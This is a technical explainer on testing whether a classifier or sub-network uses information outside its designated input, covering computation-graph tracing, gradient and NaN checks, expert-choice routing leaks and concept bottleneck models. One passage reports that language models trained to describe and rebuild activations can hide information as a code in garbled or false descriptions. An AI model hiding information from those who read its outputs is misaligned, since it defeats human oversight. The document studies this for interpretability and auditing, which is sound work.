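# Testing whether a learned classifier or sub-network uses information outside its designated input

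## What it means to use information outside the designated input

Part of a trained machine-learning system uses outside information when it responds to anything beyond the input it should work from. Engineers often give one part of a system a narrow job. For instance, a detector for the colour of a bird's tail should go by the tail. But training only adjusts the system until its answers are right, and the detector may get the tail's colour right using information from the head. Its output is then evidence about the head, even if people take it as evidence about the tail.

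The *component* is the part under test, which may be a whole classifier or any sub-network, such as a module, a layer or an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in a text). Its *designated input* is the information it should work from, and *outside information* is any other information. Most of the systems tested are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through a series of layers. *Activations* are the numbers a network computes at an internal location for a given input, and they can serve as the designated input of another component.

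### Three components

The tail detector comes from work on concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict human-readable attributes and then classify from those attributes alone. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) defines the local region of an attribute as a minimal set of input features that is enough to predict it fully. For tail colour, that region is the tail, so the tail's pixels are the designated input. The head, the body and the branch the bird sits on are outside information.

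A system that rates film reviews can be divided in a similar way. A selector picks a few words from the review, and a predictor rates the review from those words. This design is appealing because a person can read the selected words to see what the rating is based on. Those words are the predictor's designated input. The rest of the review is outside information, which a selection mask blanks out.

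The remaining component is a language model that describes another model's activations. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a target model processes a text, and a researcher copies some of its activations from one layer. The researcher then writes a prompt for the describing model, containing the layer number, some placeholder tokens and a question, and inserts the copied activations at the placeholders. The designated input is the activations and the question. Outside information includes the text the target model processed and whatever the describing model already knows about the subject. This example is harder than the other two because activations normally encode a good deal of the text that produced them.

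### Reach, presence and use

The claim that outside information "gets into" a component can mean any of three things. The information has *reach* if it could affect the component through some connection. It has *presence* if an observer can read it from the component's activations or output. The component *uses* it if changing the information while holding the designated input fixed changes the component's output.

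Reach, presence and use require different evidence. Reach depends on how the model is wired, so someone with the code can settle much of it by tracing the connections. Researchers usually test presence with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to predict a property from activations. Testing use requires an experiment that changes the outside information while keeping the designated input fixed.

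A component can use only information that has a path to it, so use implies reach. No other inference among presence, reach and use is safe. For example, information about an animal's head can be present in a detector's output without reaching the detector. If heads and tails tend to match in colour, an observer may be able to guess the head's colour from the output of a detector that receives only tail pixels.

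A network can also hold information at a location that has no effect on its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a tiny network that adds three digits, *i*, *j* and *k*. One internal unit holds *i* + *j*, another holds *k*, and a third holds the full sum. The output copies the full sum and multiplies the other two units by zero. A probe recovers *k* perfectly from the unit that holds it, but *k* affects the output only through the unit that holds the full sum. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also warns about what one may conclude from the presence of information in a network.

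Less obviously, a system can use information that no single wire reveals. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, give an example built on XOR, which outputs 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match. One wire carries the XOR of a message bit and an independent random key, and another carries the key. Neither wire alone gives any information about the message, so inspecting them one at a time finds nothing, but a node that receives both can recover the message exactly. Inspecting each wire given all the others can also fail, because if every wire is duplicated, no single wire adds anything to the rest. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore count information about the message as flowing on a wire if the wire depends on the message given *some* subset of the other wires.

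### The formal condition

Write the component as a function *f* of the designated input *d* and the outside information *z*. The component makes no use of the outside information if, for every *d*,

f(d, z) = f(d, z′) for all z and z′.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call this the global functional null, and distinguish it from weaker conditions that hold only near a particular input or require only a zero derivative at a point. Given some smoothness, the global condition implies the weaker ones, but they do not imply it. For example, a component that switches its answer once *z* passes a threshold has a zero derivative almost everywhere, so a test that measures sensitivity at a handful of inputs can easily miss the switch. One pair of *z* values with different outputs is enough to prove that the component uses *z*, but a proof that it doesn't must cover every pair,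 which is easy for a single bit but infeasible for the background of a photograph.

A claim that a network uses no outside information means little unless it specifies what "all *z*" includes. Raman and colleagues trained networks on artificial images with a triangle or a square at each of several positions. They chose the shapes independently, so that one position gave no clue about another, and the networks reached perfect accuracy. The researchers then searched for the changes to pixels *outside* a shape's region that would most disturb the prediction for that shape. On a scale from 0 to 1, they could shift the predictions of seven-layer networks by more than 0.9. When they instead compared ordinary images from the dataset that had the same shape in that region but differed elsewhere, the largest shifts averaged 0.06 in the eight-object version, once training had covered half of the available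 combinations. These networks therefore use outside information if *z* ranges over every possible array of pixels, but hardly use it if *z* ranges over backgrounds that occur in practice. Neither range is correct in general, though someone worried about deliberate attacks would want the wider one.

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a tester can either hold the random draws fixed and compare individual outputs, or compare the distributions of outputs over many draws. Holding the draws fixed is stricter because it can detect a dependence that comparing distributions misses. For example, if a component outputs *z* XOR a fresh fair coin toss, its output is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever *z* is, but flipping *z* while holding the toss fixed flips the output.

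### The observational counterpart

Often nobody can rerun the component with *z* changed, and all that exists is a log of designated inputs, outside information and outputs. Capital letters stand for these quantities as they vary across the log. The natural counterpart of the formal condition is then

I(output; Z | D) = 0.

The symbol *I* stands for mutual information, which is how much, on average, learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to guess and has only −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Mutual information is zero exactly when two variables are independent. The bar followed by *D* means "given *D*", so the mutual information is computed separately among cases with the same designated input and then averaged. The condition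 therefore requires that, once the designated input is known, learning the outside information does not further reduce uncertainty about the output.

### A two-bit example

Let *D* be a fair coin and let *Z* equal *D* with probability 0.9. Component A outputs *D*. Component B outputs *D* XOR *Z*.

| D | Z | Share of cases | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0 | 0 |
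| 1 | 1 | 45% | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 1 | 1 |

A's output matches *Z* in 90% of cases. *Z* is a fair coin, so it has 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing A's output reduces this to 0.47 bits, the uncertainty of a 90/10 coin, so the output and *Z* share 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits of information. But flipping *Z* while holding *D* fixed never changes A's output. And once *D* is known, the output is fully determined, so it shares no further information with *Z*.

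Component B outputs 1 with probability 0.1 whether *Z* is 0 or 1, so its output shares 0 bits of information with *Z* alone. But flipping *Z* while holding *D* fixed always changes the output. The conditional measure detects this dependence. Given *D*, B's output still has a 90/10 split between its two values, and learning *Z* removes all of that uncertainty, which amounts to 0.47 bits.

An auditor who relied on correlation alone would wrongly conclude that A uses outside information and that B does not. Some familiar standards also rely on statistical association. For example, demographic parity, a fairness criterion, requires a prediction to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as sex. If *Z* were the protected attribute, B would pass and A would fail.

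Conditioning on *D* gives the right answer here, but it can fail when *D* and *Z* rarely disagree. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) analyses the same arrangement, an XOR fed by a bit and a faulty copy of it, and lets the copying errors become rare. When errors fall from 10% of cases to 1%, B's conditional information drops from 0.47 to 0.08 bits. With no errors it is zero, because *D* and *Z* agree in every logged case and B always outputs 0, even though flipping *Z* would still change the output every time.

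Janzing and colleagues propose instead to measure the effect of cutting the connection from *Z* and replacing its value with an independent draw from the same distribution. In the two-bit example, this turns B's output into a fair coin flip, an influence of 1 bit at any error rate, and doesn't affect A. However, the calculation requires knowledge of how the component responds to combinations of *D* and *Z* that may never occur, which passive logging cannot provide.

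The conditional measure can also wrongly suggest that the detector uses the head. Suppose the log records tail colour only as "brown" or "grey", while the detector receives the exact shade. Among birds with brown tails, darker tails probably go with darker heads, so the detector's output will vary with the head even if it responds only to the tail. Another, unrecorded input can cause the same error.

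The two conditions agree when the component is deterministic, the log records the designated input in full, and every combination of *d* and *z* occurs. Among cases with the same *d*, the output can then vary only through *z*, so if it is also independent of *z*, it cannot vary at all. Real logs seldom meet these requirements. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) reach a similar conclusion in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*. They derive independence patterns that a predictor insensitive to *Z* must show, but a sensitive predictor can show them too, for example because some values of *Z* are missing from the data.

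### Channels and content

"The component must not use *Z*" can restrict either *channels*, meaning which inputs the component may read, or *content*, meaning which facts may affect the output by any route. The formal condition above restricts channels, because it holds the designated input fixed while *z* changes.

Veitch and colleagues formalize the content reading. Let X(z) be the input as it would have been if *Z* had taken the value *z* and everything else had stayed the same. They require that f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all *z* and *z*′. In one of their examples, a model predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review. Replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" changes the prediction, because the names indicate the genre. An engineer cannot block genre as a separate input, because it affects the prediction through the words, which are the permitted input.

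The content reading can reverse the verdicts in the two-bit example. Suppose that *Z* comes first and *D* is a faulty copy of it. Flipping *Z* while leaving any copying error in place also flips *D*. A's output then changes every time, even though A reads only *D*. B's output stays the same because both its inputs flip, so it in effect indicates whether a copying error occurred. A therefore respects the channel restriction but violates the content restriction, while B violates the channel restriction but respects the content restriction. If instead *D* comes first and *Z* is the copy, flipping *Z* leaves *D* unchanged and the original verdicts return. The log would look the same in both cases. Unlike a channel claim, a content claim therefore depends on how the inputs were produced.

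A dispute about feature attribution arises from a related ambiguity. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors, are a popular way to divide credit for a prediction among a model's inputs. Using them requires a choice about how to fill in an input that is left out. If *D* is left out of component A and filled in with a guess based on *Z*, A's average output is 0.9 when *Z* is 1 and 0.1 when *Z* is 0, so *Z* gets credit. If *D* is instead filled in without regard to *Z*, the average is 0.5 for both values of *Z*, so *Z* gets none. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the right way to drop an input is to fill it in without regard to the others. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, hold that the choice depends on the application. Filling in *D*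 without regard to *Z* is true to the model, and it is the relevant choice for testing whether a component uses an input in the channel sense, since A ignores *Z* and *Z* should therefore get no credit.

An activation-describing model may receive only activations and a question, as its channel restriction requires, but still reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. Researchers call this text inversion. It doesn't help them because they already have the text and want to learn about the target model. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) say in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that text inversion makes such models hard to evaluate.

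One way to test whether a describing model uses more than the text is to hold the text fixed and vary the model being described. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such a test on copies of four base models, with each copy fine-tuned to conceal one of three secret words. All copies of a given base model processed the same text. The secret word appeared in the descriptions at 14% to 27% of positions, and different copies yielded different words. A describing model that only rewrote the text would have given the same answer for all three copies.

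### How influence arises, and how it is imitated

The simplest way for outside information to reach a component is through a direct connection, where the component receives either the information itself as an input or activations that earlier layers have already mixed it into. For example, an image network typically combines neighbouring pixels at each layer, so an activation at the tail's position may carry information about the body.

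A component can learn to exploit such a connection when a cue outside its designated input correlates with what it predicts. In photographs of birds, Raman and colleagues found that blacking out the tail did not hinder a network's prediction of tail colour, because the network inferred it from the body or head. Across all attributes of their baseline model, covering the relevant part of the bird changed the prediction by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. The network received the whole picture, so it used outside information in the channel sense when it relied on the body or head. A detector that received only the tail could still infer other facts from the tail's pattern. It would then rely on a *proxy*, a quantity computed from permitted information that closely predicts a piece of outside information. Only a content restriction would rule that out.

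Some answers come from facts stored in the component's weights during training, not from any input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested models that describe another model's activations, using questions such as which currency a country uses. With Llama 3 as both the describing model and the model described, the version trained to read activations averaged 0.64 over six categories, and Llama 3 given only the text and the question also scored 0.64. With Ministral, the model given only the text and the question scored higher, 0.68 against 0.61.

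High scores on such questions are therefore no evidence that the describing model uses information stored in the target. The formal condition helps little here, because a stored fact is part of *f*, so there is no *z* to vary. The remedy is to find cases where the two models store different information. When Li and colleagues tested such cases, the descriptions often reflected the information stored in the describing model.

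Information can also be hidden as a code in a permitted signal. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The second model is meant to use the description's meaning, but the training objective doesn't require this. In early runs without preliminary training on ordinary summaries, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the reconstructions improved.

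*How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes a later experiment that is harder to interpret, in which a pair of models started from deliberately false descriptions. At the end of training, 99.3% of the claims in the descriptions were still implausible, yet the reconstructions captured 68% of the variation in the activations, against 70% for a normally trained pair. The second model may have learned to decode a pattern in the false claims. But it looks at least as likely that it relied mostly on the last word of the text, which the descriptions usually quoted correctly, since a pair trained only on the paragraph about the last word reached 67%.

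The test itself can also produce an effect. A tester who removes or changes outside information has to put something in its place, and the result may be *off-distribution*, unlike anything in the model's training data. For example, if a black disc covers the head in a photograph and the tail detector's output shifts, the detector may be responding to the disc rather than to the missing head. That would be *imitated influence*, a result that looks like use of outside information although the component uses none. The two-bit example has the same problem when *Z* is a perfect copy of *D*, because every flip of *Z* creates a pair of values that never occurs naturally. Component B follows a written rule, so its response to that pair is well defined, but a trained network in its place would never have been trained on such a pair, and its output could be almost anything.

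## Can outside information reach the component?

A component can use outside information only if there is a path for that information to reach it. Tracing the component's connections can therefore rule out such use without any off-distribution inputs. If there is no path, the conclusion holds for any weights and any input.

### Tracing the computation graph

A neural network is a program that computes its output in many small steps, each of which combines values from earlier steps. In the notation of *Computing Sparse Jacobians and Hessians Using Algorithmic Differentiation* (2021), each step computes a value v_k = φ_k(v_a, v_b), where φ_k is an elementary operation such as addition. Drawing an arrow from v_a and v_b to v_k at every step gives the *computation graph*. Following the arrows backwards from a component's output until only inputs remain shows which inputs have a path to that output.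 For y = x₃(x₁ + x₂), the trace ends at x₁, x₂ and x₃, so no other input to the program has a path to y.

Software can automatically trace which inputs a result depends on. The method in *Sparser, Better, Faster, Stronger* (Hill and Dalle, 2025) attaches to every number a list of the inputs it depends on. Each input's list starts with only itself, and each operation merges the lists of the numbers it combines. A *local* trace holds for one particular set of input values, while a *global* trace holds for all of them. For max(a, b), which outputs the larger of two numbers, a global trace includes both numbers, while a local trace includes only the larger one because a small change in the other has no effect.

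Only a global trace can rule out the possibility that outside information reaches the component. *Data Provenance as Automatic Differentiation* (2025) gives the example of a program that totals the cost of all items of a chosen type. When the user chooses type *a*, the total depends on the price and quantities of *a*, and a trace of that run doesn't show that the price of *b* can matter when the user chooses differently.

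A global trace can include false dependencies, such as x − x depending on x. These extra arrows in the graph don't undermine a negative result, because if there is no path with them, there is none without them. Missing arrows are more dangerous because they can hide a real path. Hill and Dalle built their tool to speed up the calculation of derivatives, so it ignores rounding, since a rounded number has a derivative of zero except where it jumps. A tester who uses such a tool has to count rounding, comparison and sorting as connections.

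Finding no path from the outside information to the component is the strongest negative result available, because it establishes the formal condition for all inputs at once, which experiments rarely can. This result holds only if the trace covers all the code that runs. It also rules out only channels from outside, so the component may still rely on a proxy in its designated input.

A check on a language model can easily leave code out. The usual kind of language model predicts each token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it, so later tokens are outside information. Engineers often verify that the model doesn't use later tokens by inspecting the attention mask, which determines the positions that each attention head may read. In *The Mask Is Not the Model*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted 192 faults that let later tokens affect earlier positions in eight public models.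 Mask inspection found none of them, because the faults were elsewhere in the network and the masks were still correct.

Reading the rest of the code worked better. Kim and colleagues compared six implementations of a procedure that processes text in chunks, and found that two, in the language models Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, combined the chunks along the wrong axis. They already knew that Zamba2 leaked, but they predicted the leak in Nemotron-H from its code and confirmed it by running the model. The faulty code runs only when some optional GPU packages are missing. They did not audit the code that runs when the packages are present, so their finding may not apply to it.

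### Gradients, changed inputs and invalid numbers

A complete trace is often impractical, so engineers also run the model and look for signs of a connection. They can compute a gradient, which measures how fast an output changes as each input changes slightly. In the procedure Andrej Karpathy describes in *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), the engineer adds up all the outputs for one example in a batch, computes the gradient of that sum with respect to every input in the batch, and confirms that only that example's inputs have non-zero gradients. The outputs should be raw scores rather than probabilities, because probabilities always sum to 1 and the gradient of a constant is zero.

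A non-zero gradient entry shows a connection, unless it is so small that rounding could explain it. A connection can also exist where the entry is zero. For example, x² has a gradient of zero at x = 0, even though it depends on x. Testing other inputs reveals the dependence in this case, but rarely helps when a component switches its answer at a threshold, because the gradient is zero on both sides.

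A large change to a forbidden input can trigger such switches. Kim and colleagues run a model on two token sequences that differ only in the last token, then compare the activations at all earlier positions, layer by layer. The leak begins at the first layer where the activations differ. This check found all 192 planted faults and identified the correct layer for each.

However, a change reveals only the connections that the test input exercises. Kim and colleagues first used sequences of 48 tokens, which were too short to expose the faults in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. Those faults appear only when the text is longer than one chunk, which is 256 tokens in Zamba2 and 128 in Nemotron-H. Three Falcon-H1 models seemed free of leaks, but the test showed no difference even when the researchers planted faults in them. This *positive control*, a case where outside information is known to have an effect,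 revealed that the models had loaded incorrectly and gave the same output whatever the input.

The remaining check inserts NaN ("not a number"), a special value that computers use for invalid results such as 0/0. Almost any arithmetic that involves NaN yields NaN. In *NaN-Propagation*, Sharpe (2025) puts NaN in one input at a time and records which outputs become NaN. This detects that x² depends on x even at x = 0. On a program that calculates the weight of an aircraft wing from 38 inputs, the check found dozens of dependencies that the usual method of making small changes to the inputs had missed.

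NaN can also falsely indicate a connection. For example, x − x is zero for any finite x, but it becomes NaN when x is NaN. Attention masks cause a similar problem in language models. A mask gives later tokens a weight of zero, but zero times NaN is NaN, so a NaN in a later token can spread to earlier positions even when the mask works. The check can also miss real connections. Comparing NaN with a threshold returns an ordinary "false", which can stop the NaN from spreading, as can programs that replace invalid values with a default. Like the other checks, this one can also miss code that the test input does not activate. When Sharpe added a strut to the wing, the pattern of dependencies changed, so he recommends repeating the check for each such setting and merging the results.

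### Rounding errors that look like leaks

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can change a sum. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two runs of a model can therefore differ slightly even without outside information.

The test in *Going Deeper With Memories* (2026) changes every byte of a text after some cutoff and measures the largest change in the model's scores up to the cutoff. It also runs the unmodified text twice to measure the noise between identical runs. The model passes only if neither difference exceeds 0.00001.

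Repeating a run does not expose every rounding effect, though. Software that serves language models processes several requests in one batch, and the make-up of the batch determines how the software groups its additions, according to *Detent* (2026). *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) found that moving a text to another row of the batch changed the scores by about 0.00001 in a GPT-2 classifier and 0.000001 in a BERT classifier, but never changed the predicted class. A tester who repeats a run with an identical batch might see no difference, and then mistake the effect of a new layout for a leak from another text. Keeping the layout fixed and changing only the contents avoids this. Using software that always adds in the same order also removed the score differences.

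Making larger changes to the forbidden input can help distinguish a leak from rounding noise. When Kim and colleagues did this, the leak in Zamba2 grew, while rounding noise stayed flat. Rounding can also hide a leak. In single precision, very weak planted leaks disappeared completely from the layer where they began, and only double precision preserved them.

### Later tokens in expert-choice routing

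A *mixture-of-experts* language model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. A router scores every token for every expert. In *token-choice* routing, each token goes to its highest-scoring experts, which can overload some experts and leave others idle. In *expert-choice* routing, each expert processes its highest-scoring tokens, up to a fixed number that is the same for every expert, so all experts do equal work.

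Tokens compete for the expert's fixed number of places. Suppose an expert takes two tokens out of four, and the first three score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If the fourth scores 0.2, the expert processes the first and second tokens, but if it scores 0.8, the expert processes the first and fourth. Whether the expert processes the second token therefore depends on a token two positions later. Since training rewards correct predictions of the next token, the router can learn to assign earlier tokens in a way that reveals later ones.

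The gradient check misses this leak. Lowering the fourth token's score from 0.8 to 0.79 doesn't change which tokens the expert selects, so the gradient through that selection is zero. Inserting NaN can also miss the leak, because if the expert selects the invalid token, the second token's output changes but is still an ordinary number. Replacing the fourth token and comparing outputs reveals the leak if the replacement changes the selection.

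Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information the assignments could carry. Suppose a layer has *N* experts and processes *T* tokens, with an average of *K* experts per token. Each expert then takes a fraction R = K/N of the tokens, or m = RT tokens. It can choose them in C(T, m) ways, where C(T, m) is the number of ways to pick *m* items from *T*. All *N* experts together have C(T, m)^N possible assignments. A choice among *M* possibilities can carry log₂ *M* bits, so the capacity per token is

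I = (N/T) log₂ C(T, m).

A simpler lower bound follows from writing out C(T, m) = T(T − 1)…(T − m + 1) / m!. Each of the *m* factors on top is greater than T − m, and m! is at most m^m. Therefore

C(T, m) > ((T − m)/m)^m = ((1 − R)/R)^(RT).

Substituting this into the capacity gives

I > (N/T) × RT × log₂((1 − R)/R) = K log₂((1 − R)/R),

because NR = K. With 2 of 16 experts active, R = 1/8 and (1 − R)/R = 7, so the bound is 2 log₂ 7 = 5.6 bits per token in each layer. Over nine layers it comes to about 50 bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 32,000, the size that Wang and colleagues used, takes only 15.

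The formula gives a lower bound on capacity, which can be loose. For long texts, the exact capacity in this example is about 8.7 bits per layer. When half the experts are active, the formula gives zero, even though the number of possible assignments is then at its largest. But a real model may leak far less than its capacity, because the calculation assumes that the router can produce any assignment, while a useful router also has to send tokens to suitable experts. At 50 bits, the assignments have ample room to reveal the next token, but the calculation doesn't establish whether they do.

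Wang and colleagues looked for the leak in practice by training a 2-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. They varied the size of the group from which each expert picked its tokens: 8,192 tokens (four training sequences), 2,048 (one sequence) or 512 (a quarter of a sequence). They expected small groups to make the leak easier to exploit. With groups of 512, the training loss, which measures prediction error, was abnormally low, by about 10%.

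They then shuffled tokens across the batch before forming the groups, so that tokens mostly competed with tokens from other contexts. This removed the abnormal drop. The evidence is persuasive because shuffling kept the group size at 512 and changed only which tokens competed. However, information could also flow from later tokens in the runs with larger groups, so the comparison cannot rule out smaller leaks in those runs.

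Wang and colleagues proposed returning to token choice and balancing the work by adjusting a bias for each expert. They based each adjustment on previous batches, since using the current text would bring back the leak. *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling with Dynamic Computation Allocation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the flexibility of expert choice to use more experts for some tokens than for others. Each expert has a cutoff score, which is a running average of the cutoffs that would have filled its places in past batches. The expert processes any token that scores above its cutoff, so tokens no longer compete for places.

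The change doesn't seem to hurt performance. In a model with 2.4 billion parameters, Sun and colleagues measured a loss of 2.620, against 2.687 for token choice. A model trained with expert choice over groups of 256,000 tokens and tested with cutoffs reached 2.621. An auditor should still check the training code for remaining paths for outside information. The first 4,000 steps use ordinary expert choice while the cutoffs settle. Training also limits each expert's load to save memory, and tokens could compete again if an expert reached that limit.

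Expert choice is legitimate in models that may read the whole text, because later tokens are then part of the designated input. Diffusion language models, for example, start from a text of blanks and fill in many positions at each step, using the context on both sides. *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such a model reached the same training loss in 10.6 hours with expert choice and 20.7 hours with token choice.

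### Batch statistics in contrastive image learning

In a well-known earlier leak, information passed between images in the same batch. *Contrastive learning* trains an image network without labels. It makes two random variants of each image, a query and a key, and the network learns to pick out each query's key from among the keys of other images. Many image networks also use *batch normalisation*, which rescales activations by their mean and variance across a batch, so the activations for one image depend on the other images in the batch.

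*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning* (2019), which introduced MoCo, reports that batch normalisation kept the network from learning good representations. Olivier Hénaff and colleagues had earlier reported similar trouble and avoided batch normalisation. The MoCo researchers split each batch across several GPUs, and each GPU normalised its own share. A query and its key were on the same GPU, grouped with the same other images. The MoCo researchers suggested that the shared statistics identified that group, which let the network narrow down the right key without learning much about the image.

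To fix this, they shuffled the keys across GPUs before processing them and restored the order afterwards, so that a query and its key were processed with different sets of images. Without shuffling, accuracy on the matching task quickly rose above 99.9%, while accuracy at recognising objects in validation images soon fell. The problem also appeared in a simpler method that processes queries and keys together, but not in one that takes its keys from earlier batches, where the statistics already differ. This supports the signature explanation, which the researchers offered only as a possibility.

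*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) lists other remedies. Some researchers computed the statistics across all GPUs, which leaves no difference between groups for the network to detect. Others used layer normalisation, which uses only an image's own activations and so removes the path altogether.

### What a path leaves open

After the keys were shuffled, each key's activations still depended on the other images on its GPU, so a trace would show a path between images both before and after shuffling. But that path no longer helped the network find the right key.

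A network may also learn to ignore a path. Karpathy describes a common bug in which code mixes information from different examples in a batch. The network typically still trains reasonably well because it learns to ignore the other examples. A path therefore shows only that a component could use outside information. For a tail-colour detector that receives the whole photograph, a trace will typically find a path from every pixel, whether the detector relies on the tail or the head.

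## Changing the outside information while the designated input stays fixed

A tester can check whether a component uses outside information that is able to reach it by changing that information, keeping the designated input fixed and comparing the outputs. The result depends on whether the tester makes a worst-case change, substitutes realistic information or masks the information.

### Worst-case changes, realistic changes and masks

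Raman and colleagues define a measure for each kind of change. Their detector gives an image *x* a score between 0 and 1 for each of *k* concepts. The score for concept *j* is g_j(x), and the concept's local region in the image, such as the tail's pixels, is L_j(x).

*Locality leakage* is the largest change in score that pixels outside the local region can cause:

leakage = (1/k) Σ_j max |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|, where x′ equals x everywhere in L_j(x).

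The researchers search for x′ with projected gradient descent. They repeatedly adjust the pixels slightly in the direction that most changes the score, while keeping the local region fixed. The search may miss the true maximum, so a low result is weaker evidence than a high one.

*Locality intervention* swaps in another image from the dataset:

intervention = (1/k) Σ_j max |g_j(x′) − g_j(x)|, where x′ is a dataset image with the same label for concept j.

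This keeps the images realistic but doesn't hold the designated input fixed. Two photographs labelled "brown tail" have different tail pixels, so a detector that received only the tail could score them differently. A high value therefore doesn't prove that the detector uses the rest of the bird. The problem is smaller for the artificial shapes, where one triangle looks much like another.

*Locality masking* covers part of the image with a constant colour. Let M_i(x) be the image with the region of concept *i* covered. Then

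relevant masking = (1/k) Σ_j |g_j(M_j(x)) − g_j(x)|,

irrelevant masking = (1/k) Σ_j mean_i |g_j(M_i(x)) − g_j(x)|,

where the mean runs over concepts *i* whose regions don't overlap the region of *j*. Only irrelevant masking holds the designated input fixed. Relevant masking supplies a yardstick, because it shows how strongly the detector reacts when it loses the evidence it should be using.

### Results on shapes, birds and everyday scenes

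On the artificial shapes, seven-layer detectors had a leakage of 1.0, the highest possible value, even though other positions contained no information about the right answer. Raman and colleagues also ran the search with a penalty for changing the original image, and still found small alterations with a leakage near 1. Shallow and deep detectors differed widely in locality leakage but scored almost the same on existing measures of information leaking between concepts.

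The researchers used masks on photographs. They also tested two newer designs: concept embedding models, which represent each concept by a vector, and probabilistic models, which add a measure of uncertainty to that vector.

| Detector | Birds, relevant part masked | Birds, irrelevant part masked | Scenes, relevant object masked | Scenes, irrelevant object masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.113 | 0.107 | 0.144 | 0.095 |
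| Concept embedding | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Probabilistic | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

On birds, the baseline reacted about equally to relevant and irrelevant masking, whether the masks were black or the average colour. The newer designs have low irrelevant-masking scores, but on birds their detectors also barely react when the relevant part is masked, so the low scores are poor evidence that the detectors rely on that part.

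### What drives the leakage, and which remedies failed

Raman and colleagues varied the depth of their detectors from three to seven layers. Leakage on the shapes was at least 0.4 at every depth and tended to rise with depth. Deeper networks usually have more parameters and a larger *receptive field*, the area of the image that can affect a unit, so the researchers held each constant in turn. The seven-layer detectors still had a leakage of 1.0. The pattern may be specific to convolutional networks, which process images patch by patch, because extra layers did not consistently raise leakage in fully connected networks.

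The results of realistic changes depended more on the training data. When training covered half of the available concept combinations, the intervention measure fell to 0.14 on both birds and scenes. Concepts are hard to separate when the training data contains few combinations of them. For example, if cherries are the only fruit in a dataset, "red fruit" and "circular fruit" always occur together, and a detector for one can be mistaken for a detector for the other.

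A theorem in the same work puts a number on this. Suppose a network already knows some concepts perfectly, and their values supply *s* clues to an unknown concept. Each clue occurs with probability at least β and, when it occurs, is right with probability at least 1 − α. The network follows the first clue that occurs and guesses "absent" if none does. Its error is then at most

α + (1 − β)^s.

With ten clues, β = 0.3 and α = 0.05, this comes to 0.05 + 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.08. A tail detector could therefore be right 92% of the time without any tail pixels. The proof assumes that the clues are independent, which the parts of a bird are not. It also shows only that such a detector exists, so experiments are needed to determine whether training finds it.

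Several standard remedies failed on the shapes. With early stopping, no stopping point gave both perfect accuracy and low leakage. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, reduced leakage to 0.5 only when it also lowered accuracy. Adversarial training, which adds worst-case images to the training data, left leakage between 0.6 and 0.9. Connecting the label predictor directly to the image, so that the concept scores need not carry all the information for the label, left leakage near 1 in the deeper detectors.

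*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem on birds to the labels. CUB is the standard dataset of bird photographs, and researchers usually give every image of a species the same concept labels. These shared labels match the annotations of individual images only about 82% of the time, partly because many photographs don't show the labelled part. A detector that recognises the species from its head can therefore get the tail label right even when the tail isn't visible.

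The same researchers built a detector in which each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 × 33 pixels. This limits how much of the image a score can depend on, but training still determines which patch is used. With species-level labels, the patch used was near the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. With labels for individual images, the figures were 59% and 46%. The detector therefore still used the head to score body concepts, despite its small receptive field.

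### Comparing a mask with control masks

Covering part of an image may disturb a network regardless of what that part contains, so later work compares the mask of interest with control masks. Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part that a concept refers to and, for comparison, random areas and unrelated parts. In a concept embedding model, blurring the relevant part lowered the score by 0.034, which was 0.017 more than blurring a random area and 0.003 more than blurring an unrelated part. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so the blur removed information that the model as a whole was using.

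The patch-based detector reacted far more strongly. Its score fell by 0.437 when the right part was out of view, by roughly 0.08 under random blurs, and by roughly 0.28 under blurs over unrelated parts. The gap between 0.08 and 0.28 is good evidence that the detector uses outside information, since general disturbance should affect both blur conditions.

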